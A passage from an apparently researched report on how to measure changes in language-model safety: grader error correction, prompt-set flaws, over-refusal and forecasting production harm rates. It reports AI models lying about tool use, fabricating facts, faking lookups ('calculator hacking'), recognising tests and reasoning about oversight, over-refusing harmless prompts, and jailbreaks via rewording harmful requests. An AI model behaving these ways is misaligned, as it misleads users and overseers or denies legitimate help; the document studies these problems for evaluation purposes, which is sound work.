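The same thing can happen without deliberate rewriting. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared a model's answers with and without a memory of earlier tasks, using Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the grader. A person checked 855 pairs of answers. The grader wrongly flagged 35 of the 772 safe answers without memory (4.5%) and 112 of the 678 safe answers with it (16.5%). According to the human labels, memory raised the harmful share from 9.7% to 20.7%, or 11 points. The grader's labels imply a rise from 13.3% to 33.6%, or 20 points,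 which is nearly twice as large.

Safety interventions are especially likely to change a model's style. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes earlier work in which an apology at the start of an answer shifted graders' preferences by up to 98%, and safety-trained models apologise often. The paper also warns that circuit breakers, a defence that trains models to answer dangerous requests with garbled text, may confuse graders further. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two graders that often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

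### Harder cases for graders

Jailbreaks can also distort outputs, so a grader that performs well on ordinary answers may do badly in a test full of attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examined this with 100 harmful requests, four open-weight models and five attack methods, one of which was simply asking. A version of StrongREJECT flagged answers as harmful, and people then rated 6,642 of the flagged answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. Four other graders labelled the same answers.

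On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time, the graders' accuracy was often close to 50%. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Changing the score at which an answer counts as harmful did not help much. A grader's AUROC is the chance that it scores a random harmful answer above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama's answers was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. Combining graders didn't solve the problem, because on some requests almost all of them agreed on the wrong answer.

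These chance-level results apply only to answers that one grader had already flagged, because people labelled no others. The test therefore left out most of the obvious refusals, which graders tend to get right. But an attack success rate counts flagged answers, so errors among them matter a great deal. They matter even more when the tester allows many tries per request. If a grader wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless answers 92% of the time. In one comparison, an attack that relies on repeated sampling had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest after it.

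How much graders agree also depends on the topic. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave the same answers to six language models and asked each whether the answer was safe. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In English, alpha was 0.60 for 56 requests about violence, crime and similar subjects, but −0.04 for 300 requests about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance.

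The graders' labels in the advice group matched 74% of the time, but this doesn't show that they can recognise harm, because most of them called nearly everything safe and so would often agree anyway. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the answers unsafe, on the grounds that an AI system shouldn't give such advice at all. The study had no human labels to show who was right, so it measures disagreement between graders and not their error. Still, a developer could make an apparently safe model look unsafe by changing the grader. Style also affected the labels here, as Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety verdicts matched only 78% of the time across paraphrases of the same advice.

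### Correcting the measured rate

If the tester knows TPR and FPR, they can solve the error formula for the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts it to language models and adds a confidence interval. In the disclaimer example, the corrected rate is 20% both before training, (22 − 5)/(90 − 5), and after it, (13 − 5)/(45 − 5), so the correction removes the false improvement.

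This correction works only because it uses a separate TPR for each version of the model. Human labels are expensive, so a developer may be tempted to measure the grader's error rates on the old model's outputs and use them for both versions. The corrected rate after training would then be (13 − 5)/(90 − 5) = 9.4%. The apparent fall would grow from 9 points to 10.6, so the correction would make the comparison worse.

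Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an extreme case of this with real models. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy on biology questions was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but one grader marked Gemma's answers much less accurately than Qwen's. Its raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points that excluded the true difference.

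Correcting each model with its own error rates removed the confident mistake, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The interval is that wide because the correction divides by (TPR − FPR). An error of one point in the measured rate becomes 1.2 points after correction if that difference is 0.85, 2.5 points if it is 0.40, and 10 points if it is 0.10. The difference was about 0.09 for Gemma's biology answers, and no formula can recover much information from the labels of a grader that poor.

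The correction is also unreliable at low rates. A tester who estimates an FPR of 5% from 200 harmless outputs knows it only to within about 3 points either way, so they can't distinguish a true harm rate of 1% from zero. If the measured rate is below the FPR, the formula gives a negative answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the measured rate by the share of flagged outputs that people confirm as harmful. This removes false alarms but doesn't account for harm the grader missed, so it can't detect the problem in the disclaimer example.

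Fiedler had better results with a method called PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to refine them. People label a sample of the model's outputs, and the estimate is

human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate on the full test − grader's rate in the sample),

where λ depends on how informative the grader is. If the grader is useless, λ goes to zero and the tester is left with the human estimate. In the biology comparison PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds TPR and FPR into the estimation itself and lets them differ between kinds of output, which could help when a grader handles refusals well and stories badly.

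### What a developer should do

A developer should grade the old and new outputs with the same version of the same grader and the same instructions. Souly and colleagues note that the provider of a remotely hosted grader may change it, which would make earlier results impossible to reproduce. If last year's outputs still exist, grading them again is therefore better than reusing last year's labels. A downloaded grader is easier to keep unchanged. Where possible, the grader should also come from a different model family than the model being tested, since some language models favour their own writing.

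The grader should not know which version of the model wrote an answer. The tester can mix the two sets of outputs in random order and remove names, dates and system prompts that would identify the version. People who check the grader should not know the version either, and they should not see the grader's verdicts. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, for example, a person labelled 185 answers without seeing the grader's labels. The person and the grader agreed on unsafe compliance with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Blinding can't hide a change in style, so the tester still needs separate checks on each version.

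For those checks, people need to label random samples of the old and new outputs, including some that the grader passed as harmless. For example, a grader might flag 200 of 4,000 outputs, or 5%, after an intervention. People check 100 of the flagged outputs and find 60 harmful, which suggests that about 120 of the 200 are harmful. They also check 300 of the 3,800 unflagged outputs and find 3 harmful, which suggests another 38. The estimated true rate is 158 in 4,000, or about 4%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged outputs, because finding 3 in 300 is compatible with anything from about 8 to 110 missed cases. A developer who labels only flagged outputs would not learn about these missed cases.

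Fiedler recommends publishing the grader's error rates for each model, with confidence intervals, along with the difference in TPR − FPR between the models. Using one set of error rates for both models is justified only if the interval for that difference includes zero, but this condition is not enough on its own. In his comparison on mathematics questions, the intervals included zero, yet the shared correction still showed a clear gap between two models that were almost exactly equal. If the error rates differ or the grader is poor, he advises developers to make a weaker claim rather than pick the correction that gives the most favourable result.

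## Which prompts make a fair before-and-after test?

A test with badly chosen prompts is unreliable even if the grader is perfect. Most developers start from public sets of harmful requests, which are free and let outsiders repeat the test. These sets vary a lot in quality, and some are several years old.

### The main public sets

AdvBench is the oldest prompt set still in wide use. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) released it with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a paper on automated jailbreaks. Its 520 instructions are short and blunt, and chatbots mostly refused such requests even then. AdvBench is therefore useful for studying attacks, because any harmful answer is probably due to the attack, but less useful to developers, because a model that already refuses nearly every prompt has little room to improve.

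For HarmBench, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) summarised the usage policies of four AI companies, then wrote by hand 510 requests for behaviour that would break laws or widely held norms. Of these, 110 include an image. The other 400 are 200 plain requests, 100 that ask for copyrighted text, and 100 that come with a passage of context, which makes them specific enough that a search engine could not easily answer them.

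Several later sets borrow from these two or extend them:

- JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar themes.
- StrongREJECT, the source of the grader described earlier, has 313 harmful questions.
- SORRY-Bench spreads 440 requests over 44 narrow categories of risk. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) chose it as one of the most comprehensive sets available.
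- *SciHazard* (2026) has 2,400 harmful science questions and 600 harmless ones. Its authors started from official lists of dangerous materials and documented attacks, and people inspected every question.

Models now score too similarly on some older prompt sets for those sets to distinguish between them. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined the results of 81 models on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. On three of its four sets of harmful requests, models passed between 92% and 94% of the items on average. A set like this can still show that an intervention has made a good model worse, but it leaves little room to show an improvement. On HarmBench the average was 67%, under a rule that required a perfect score from two graders.

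HarmBench is therefore still informative, but its total score mixes different behaviours. Stewart and colleagues found that a single tendency to refuse could not explain which models passed which items. Models' results on plain requests and on requests with context correlated at 0.79, but their results on copyright correlated with the other two at only 0.45 and 0.60, probably because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model has memorised it. An intervention that erased a few novels from a model's memory could improve its HarmBench score without making it less likely to help with cybercrime.

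A prompt set's popularity is not good evidence of its quality. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) studied 31 safety benchmarks and found that researchers tended to adopt those with prominent authors and code that runs. Only 39% of the code repositories ran without changes, so two teams using the same benchmark may be running slightly different tests.

### Requests that are not harmful

A harmful-output rate means little if full answers to the prompts would harm nobody. Chouldechova and colleagues re-ran the comparison from the survey of 17 jailbreak methods and found this problem in its prompts. The 160 prompts cover 16 categories of restricted content, with ten in each. They checked the ten prompts on political activities against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Answering would clearly have broken the policy for one prompt, was borderline for seven, and was clearly allowed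 for two.

Many of these prompts ask only whether the model can do something. When one asked for help with posts for a political campaign, Llama 3 asked for more details, which is hardly a violation. The survey still reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented this as a failure of OpenAI's ban on political uses.

A before-and-after test that uses prompts like these counts unnecessary refusals as improvements. If the old model answered all ten political prompts and the new one refused all ten, the measured rate of harmful outputs would fall from 100% to 0%, even though between two and nine of the new refusals would be mistakes.

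Reading the prompts is the obvious way to find faulty ones. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports reading about 25 prompts and 25 answers before accepting a benchmark. If a tenth of the prompts were faulty, a random sample of 25 would miss all the faulty ones only about 7% of the time. But 25 prompts from a set of 160 would typically include only one or two from a category of ten prompts, so it is better to sample from each category. *ManagerBench* (2025) had people rate how harmful its machine-written workplace scenarios seemed, and the main part of the set keeps only those they clearly saw as harmful.

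### Near-duplicates and alarming wording

*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) measured duplication in AdvBench and the plain requests in HarmBench by scoring the similarity of every pair of prompts, with 1 for identical meaning. More than 45% of AdvBench's prompts had a near-duplicate at a similarity of 0.95 or above, and more than 11% had one at 0.99. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had fewer duplicates, 16% at that threshold, compared with 3.5% in the matching sample of mathematics problems.

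Duplicate prompts make the sample smaller than it looks and give some requests extra weight. Suppose 50 of 500 prompts are versions of one request that the old model always granted. Training the model to refuse that request would lower the measured rate of harmful outputs by 10 percentage points.

Golchin and Wetter also found that the prompts are full of phrases such as "steal" and "without getting caught", which a person with something to hide would probably avoid. To see how much this matters, they had a language model rewrite the requests without the alarming wording while keeping their harmful aim. They put both versions to ten models, after removing near-duplicates from AdvBench and leaving out the 25 StrongREJECT prompts that come from AdvBench. The average shares of harmful answers were:

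| Prompt set | Prompts used | Original wording | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench (plain requests) | 200 | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.5% | 88.1% |

Models with a good reputation for safety did little better than the average. On AdvBench, rewriting the requests raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate of unsafe answers from 1.9% to 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 3.7's from 2.4% to 79.7%. The rates rose even though answers to the rewritten requests counted only if they were practical as well as unsafe, which is a stricter standard than the one used for the original requests.

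The size of the rise should be treated with some caution because GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and graded the answers, and newer models may respond differently. The rewriting also changed the setting of many requests, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the words. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) suggests that words alone have a modest effect. It sorted AdvBench requests by whether they contained trigger words, and the model under test refused 100% of both groups. In a second model that refused less often, the words made a small difference. But even AdvBench requests without trigger words state their aim openly, so the changed setting and less obvious aim of the rewritten requests probably explain much of the rise that Golchin and Wetter found.

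In either case, a low rate on these sets mainly shows that a model refuses harmful requests when they are stated openly. Safety training could lower a model's AdvBench rate from 4% to zero without changing how it responds to harmful requests worded more discreetly.

### Overlap with the training data

Anyone can train on a public prompt set, deliberately or by accident. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a team that tests a system and, months later, tests a new version on the same prompts, unaware that the developers have since added those prompts to the training data. Although the procedure was the same both times, the second result is no longer a valid measurement, because the new version may only have learned to refuse those particular requests.

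To prevent this, Mazeika and colleagues split HarmBench into 100 development requests and 410 test requests. They forbid developers to tune anything on the test requests or on others with the same meaning. Banning those matters too, because a search for exact copies would miss a paraphrase.

Sets with different names may also share prompts, as StrongREJECT and AdvBench do. *COSMIC* (2025), which looks for the activation pattern associated with refusal in a model, took its harmful training and validation prompts from AdvBench, HarmBench and two other sets. To test such a method on StrongREJECT, researchers would first have to remove the shared prompts.

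Training data can resemble a test even if it contains none of the test's prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trains models on 18 types of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Several of these types, such as figurative language and safe targets, are also categories in XSTest, a common test of unnecessary refusals. A model that does well on XSTest after this training may have learned to handle those types of request without getting better at judging harm in general.

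A developer can look for this problem by running both versions of the model on the public prompts and on new prompts that neither has seen. If the rate of harmful outputs falls from 15% to 1% on the public prompts but only from 15% to 11% on the new ones, most of the improvement is specific to the public set.

New prompts can also reveal differences that older ones miss. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generated safety prompts from a database of documented AI incidents. Google's Gemma 3 models scored within 1.1 points of each other on the older tests. On the new prompts, the smallest model scored 93.8% and the largest 85.5%.

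Old and new prompts can also disagree for reasons other than contamination. Deniz and colleagues ranked 24 models on nine older tests combined and again on the new prompts, and found almost no relation between the two rankings. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was −0.016. Two of the nine tests measured offensive language in the output rather than refusal of harmful requests, and without them tau rose to 0.67.

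### Prompts chosen because the old model failed

Developers often collect prompts that drew harmful answers from a model, improve the model and then test it on the same prompts. This comparison favours the new model even if nobody trains on those prompts.

Suppose an old and a new model are identical, and each gives a harmful answer to any prompt 10% of the time. A developer tests the old model on 1,000 prompts and keeps only the 100 or so that it answers harmfully. The old model's recorded rate on these prompts is therefore 100%. The new model answers about 10 of them harmfully, so its rate is about 10%. The developer reports a fall of about 90 percentage points, although the two models behave identically.

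Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Cases chosen for an extreme result tend to be less extreme the next time, because luck played a part in the first result. Real prompts differ in how often they succeed, which makes the effect smaller. If *p* is the chance that a given prompt draws a harmful answer, an identical model's expected rate on the collected failures is

E[*p*²]/E[*p*],

where E is the average over all the original prompts. Imagine that 50 of the 1,000 prompts always succeed, 500 succeed 10% of the time and 450 never do. The old model again fails about 100 prompts, 50 from each of the first two groups. An identical model would fail all 50 from the first group and about 5 from the second, for a rate of 55%. The false improvement is now 45 points.

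Running the old model again on the collected prompts corrects for this kind of luck. In the first example, the old model would also score about 10% the second time, so the difference would disappear.

A fresh run does not solve the problem if the two models have different weaknesses. Suppose that, out of 1,000 prompts, the old model always fails one group of 100 and the new model always fails a different 100. Both fail 10% of the full set. But on the old model's failures alone, the old model fails 100% and the new one fails none. The result would be reversed if the developer had collected the new model's failures instead. A collection of past failures is useful for checking whether particular faults have been fixed, but it can't show which model is safer overall.

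The choice of prompts should therefore not depend on how either version answered them. Deniz and colleagues wanted prompts that would distinguish between models, so they had to use some models' answers to select them. They used two groups of models to guide and select the prompts, then ranked a third group that they had not used in the selection.

Prompt selection can also bias the test against the new model. The harmful prompts in *COSMIC* are ones that the original model refused. That is sensible for the paper's purpose, but in a before-and-after test on such prompts, the original model's rate of harmful outputs would automatically be zero, so the new model could only look the same or worse.

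### Why harmless prompts belong in the test

A model that refuses every prompt has a harmful-output rate of zero, which is a perfect score. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a similar weakness in R-Judge, a test in which models decide whether an AI agent's behaviour was safe. Answering "unsafe" every time scored better than five of the systems tested.

Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal. It mostly affects requests that look dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts of this kind and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. OR-Bench applies the same idea to 80,000 prompts. Among the 32 models tested on OR-Bench, those that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

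The size of these sets varies between studies, so a developer should record the exact version. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, used 214 safe prompts from XSTest and 962 hand-checked ones from OR-Bench.

Ordinary tasks are a poor substitute for look-alike prompts because they can miss an increase in refusals of harmless requests. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested several defences on science questions, mathematics and programming. With two of them, Self-Reminder and RPO, fewer than 1% of these tasks were refused on average. On XSTest's harmless look-alike prompts, the model refused 12.2% without a defence, 20.6% with Self-Reminder and 28.3% with RPO.

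The harmless prompts also need a different grader. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a harm classifier correctly labels an unnecessary refusal as safe, since a refusal contains nothing harmful. The tester therefore has to check separately whether the model refused.

Over-refusal can also indicate what an intervention has changed. Safety training often teaches models to open with a stock refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that these phrases make models rely more on superficial features of a request. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B only on the reasons for refusing, it still declined a question about blowing up a house but answered a harmless question that sounded similar. If a model answers fewer harmful requests after an intervention but also fewer harmless ones that resemble them, it has probably learned to avoid certain words, and the harmful answers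 may return when someone words the request differently.

Youden's *J* is a useful summary. Here it is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that refuses nothing also scores 0. Suppose an intervention raises refusals from 85% to 99% on harmful prompts and from 5% to 40% on harmless ones. If every answer to a harmful prompt is harmful, the harmful-output rate falls from 15% to 1%, but *J* falls from 0.80 to 0.59. It is best to report both refusal rates as well, because people may reasonably disagree about how many unnecessary refusals to accept to prevent a harmful answer.

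*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to 19 models with 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts form 47 groups of three. Each group sets the same type of task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, and either a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate but had the highest *J*, at 0.787.

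The researchers' results include a real before-and-after comparison, in which *J*, a measure of how differently a model treats the risk levels, was 65% lower for Claude Opus 4.7 than for earlier versions. The model was also no better at detecting the most sensitive requests. Nearly all of the strict refusals by Anthropic's models carried the same policy code, so the researchers suspect the surrounding service more than the weights. The researchers work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and designed the main prompts as legitimate research tasks, so a high *J* does not show that every refusal was right.

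### Building a sound set

Ideally, the people who assemble the test work separately from those who train the model, and they finalise the prompts before running either version. Weidener and colleagues, for example, froze their prompts before testing any model. The prompts should also come from different sources than the training data. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) follows this rule in studying how the opening words of an answer affect refusals. It searches for effective openings using prompts from two sources, then tests those openings on XSTest.

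Each harmful prompt should have a harmless partner that differs from it as little as possible. If the harmful prompts are longer or use more technical language, a model could distinguish them by those features instead of by the danger. Weidener and colleagues therefore checked that the length of their prompts did not differ significantly between risk levels, and that no technical term appeared at only one level.

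The prompt set should cover several kinds of harm and be large enough to measure the changes that matter. Results should be reported for each kind, because an average can hide a large improvement on hate speech and a decline on cybercrime. Within each category, the wording should range from blunt to discreet, and some prompts can come from ordinary user traffic.

Finally, part of the set should stay private so that nobody can train on it. Outsiders can't inspect that part, which is a good reason to publish the rest and describe how people wrote both. Repeated use also makes the private prompts less reliable. If a developer tries twenty versions of an intervention and releases the one that scores best on them, that score will be partly luck, as with the collected failures. The developer therefore needs a final group of prompts to use only once, after choosing the version to release. *How Should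 AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends checking for contamination and tracking how long a set remains valid, since even a good set eventually needs replacing.

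## Do test results predict what happens in real use?

A test only shows how a model responds to the prompts in it, even if the prompts are well chosen and the responses are graded without error. To find out whether users get the same improvement, a developer has to look at production traffic, the conversations people have with the released model. By then any harm has already happened, so researchers at OpenAI have tried to forecast the rates of harmful outputs before release.

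### Replaying old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method with five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add any to the list.
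4. Have a grader label every reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader with the same instructions on the new model's real replies, and compare.

They tried this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before answering. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate and emotional dependence, and the other nine mostly concern dishonest conduct, such as inventing the result of a search. The sample excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not let OpenAI use their data, so the results may not apply to them.

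Williams and colleagues compared the method with two simpler forecasts. The first, "no change", assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The second relies on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which come from real conversations where earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI reports results on these prompts in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models.

### Will a rate rise or fall?

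Challenging Prompts exist for nine of the content categories, and there were three changes of model, which makes 27 comparisons. In 13 of them the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Over all 27 comparisons, the scores were 20 and 16. These five examples include successes and failures of both methods:

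| Category and models | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Simulation, per 100,000 replies | Real traffic, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, GPT-5.2 → 5.4 | 2.1% → 5.7% | 14.3 → 25.1 | 17.8 → 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 → 5.1 | 1.8% → 4.1% | 26.1 → 14.3 | 35.2 → 19.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 → 5.4 | 7.7% → 0.0% | 19.7 → 12.0 | 13.2 → 11.4 |
| Extremism, GPT-5.2 → 5.4 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 4.6 |
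| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 → 5.2 | 6.6% → 3.9% | 56.2 → 37.8 | 53.0 → 88.7 |

Results on selected prompts can be very misleading, as the figures for non-violent wrongdoing show. GPT-5.4 no longer failed on any of the Challenging Prompts, but in real use it failed only about 14% less often than GPT-5.2. Testing a new model on prompts that earlier models failed also tends to overstate its improvement, because of regression to the mean.

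The gap between 92% and 54% is less decisive than it looks, partly because three of the six wrong predictions from the Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where every model scored perfectly and the test could not predict any change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 7. Across all 13 cases, the simulation alone was right in five and the Challenging Prompts alone in none. If the two methods were equally good, a split that lopsided would occur about 6% of the time.

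### How close did the forecasts come?

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, such a forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000. Forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but even a crude forecast would correlate well because some categories are a hundred times more common than others.

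"No change" is a harder test, since a new model often behaves much like the old one. Williams and colleagues publicly registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4 before looking at its traffic: that the simulation would beat "no change", that it would beat the Challenging Prompts, and that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in 0.003% or more of replies. They scored each forecast *p* against the real traffic with

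−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)]/*N*,

where *N* is the number of replies and *K* the number that the grader flagged. The score is lower when the forecast makes the observed count less surprising.

The simulation scored better than "no change" in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It scored better than the Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories and on average (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't count this second result as confirmation, because they had to correct an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes. Their search found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's traffic, which supports the last hypothesis if, as they assume, the search catches any kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

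The timing also weakens the result. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, but these did not clearly beat either alternative (p = 0.64 against "no change" and 0.13 against the Challenging Prompts). After the release, the team improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. These were still blind, because nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

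A few common behaviours largely determine the average score. GPT-5.2 lied about its use of tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that this rate would rise to 198 for GPT-5.4, close to the real figure of 207. For fabricated facts, it predicted 127, but the real figure was 322. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been more accurate, at 268. In the average score, the poor forecast for fabricated facts cancels out the good one for tool use.

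The simulation predicted rates better than an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The simulation may well be most useful when behaviour changes a lot. However, the assumption is easier to beat in those 11 categories because it is always wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 there, and a developer can't know before release which categories will change that much.

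The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as though it had looked something up. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a fall of about 85%, but the rate more than tripled. The method did better when calculator hacking was new. Williams and colleagues found that their automated search would have caught it before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared, although they ran that search in hindsight.

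### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the live service, or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release. Apart from sampling noise, any gap between these replies and the ones it gave in the live service must come from the environment. Comparing these replies with its replies to GPT-5.2 users' conversations shows the effect of the change in conversations.

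The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the problem came from the software that generated the replies, which differed from the software used in the live service. They say they have since fixed it.

Tools pose a more basic problem because an agent that edits files or sends messages can't safely repeat those actions on live systems. Another language model has to simulate the tools' responses. In a test on coding tasks by OpenAI's employees, a judge model tried to tell real transcripts from simulated ones, given one of each. At first, it wrongly picked the simulated transcript 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, past tool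 responses and read-only versions of network services.

### Can outsiders make the same forecast?

Only the developer has recent private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. For each new model, they replayed 100,000 conversations. OpenAI says these were a representative sample, unlike the difficult prompts that other researchers have picked from WildChat to build benchmarks.

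Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less often in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. This accuracy is good enough for a rough outside check but too low to confirm a modest improvement. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Without it, the average error for misaligned conduct rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

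WildChat may work unusually well for OpenAI's models because it consists of ChatGPT conversations. Predictions based on it may not be as accurate for other companies' models or for agents that use many tools.

### How recognisable are conventional tests?

A test can also fail to predict real use because the model recognises the test and behaves differently. To see how recognisable tests are, Williams and colleagues collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 in several conventional tests, in real conversations and in simulated ones. They then asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each transcript came from a test. They also used monitors to search the model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any discussion of how people would grade or oversee it.

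| Measure | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classes the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning considers grading or oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

Simulated conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real ones on every measure, and the separate copy classed 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests. Conventional tests were often recognisable from something as simple as an exam-style question or a request for a file with a standard name. Many of the real conversations that looked like tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

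The figures near 100% show that a model can recognise these tests when asked, but not that GPT-5.2 was thinking about a test while it answered. Its reasoning suggests that this happened much less often.

### Why traffic before and after is not a clean experiment

Measuring real traffic after release avoids the need for a forecast, but comparing rates before and after an intervention can mislead if the mix of conversations changes. Suppose that 1,000 of every 100,000 conversations touch on self-harm and the model handles 5% of those badly, or 50 conversations. The developer then releases a new model that also handles 5% badly, but for unrelated reasons only 600 of the next 100,000 conversations touch on self-harm. The number handled badly falls to 30, a 40% drop that the new model did not cause.

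Users may also respond to the intervention. Some who get more refusals will give up or move to another service, and others will learn to rephrase their requests. Developers change system prompts, filters and the rules for choosing which model answers. A new filter alone can lower the rate of harmful outputs in real use.

These changes can be large. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates and found that a typical category varied more during one model's release than between one model and the next. The difference between models was greater only for the categories with the largest changes. System prompt updates during a release probably explain some of the variation within it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing users.

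An A/B test, which gives two versions to different users during the same period, is a better design. If users are assigned at random, both versions receive similar requests, and outside events affect both similarly. Replaying the same conversations with both models holds the requests fixed, but it can't show how users would react to the new model's replies.

None of these designs measures very rare disasters well. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of a million. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure just below that rate could still occur almost 500 times in 100 million messages. A low rate of harmful outputs in ordinary traffic is also poor evidence that the model has lost dangerous knowledge, because few users try hard to extract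 it.

### Published figures from live traffic

Developers seldom publish before-and-after rates from real use. One exception is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which compares an October update of GPT-5 with the 15 August version. OpenAI estimated how much less often replies in real use fell short of its guidelines, and tested both versions on more than 1,000 selected hard conversations in each area. The table converts the test scores into failure rates.

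| Area | Fall in traffic | Failures on selected conversations | Fall on selected conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 73% → 8% | 89% |
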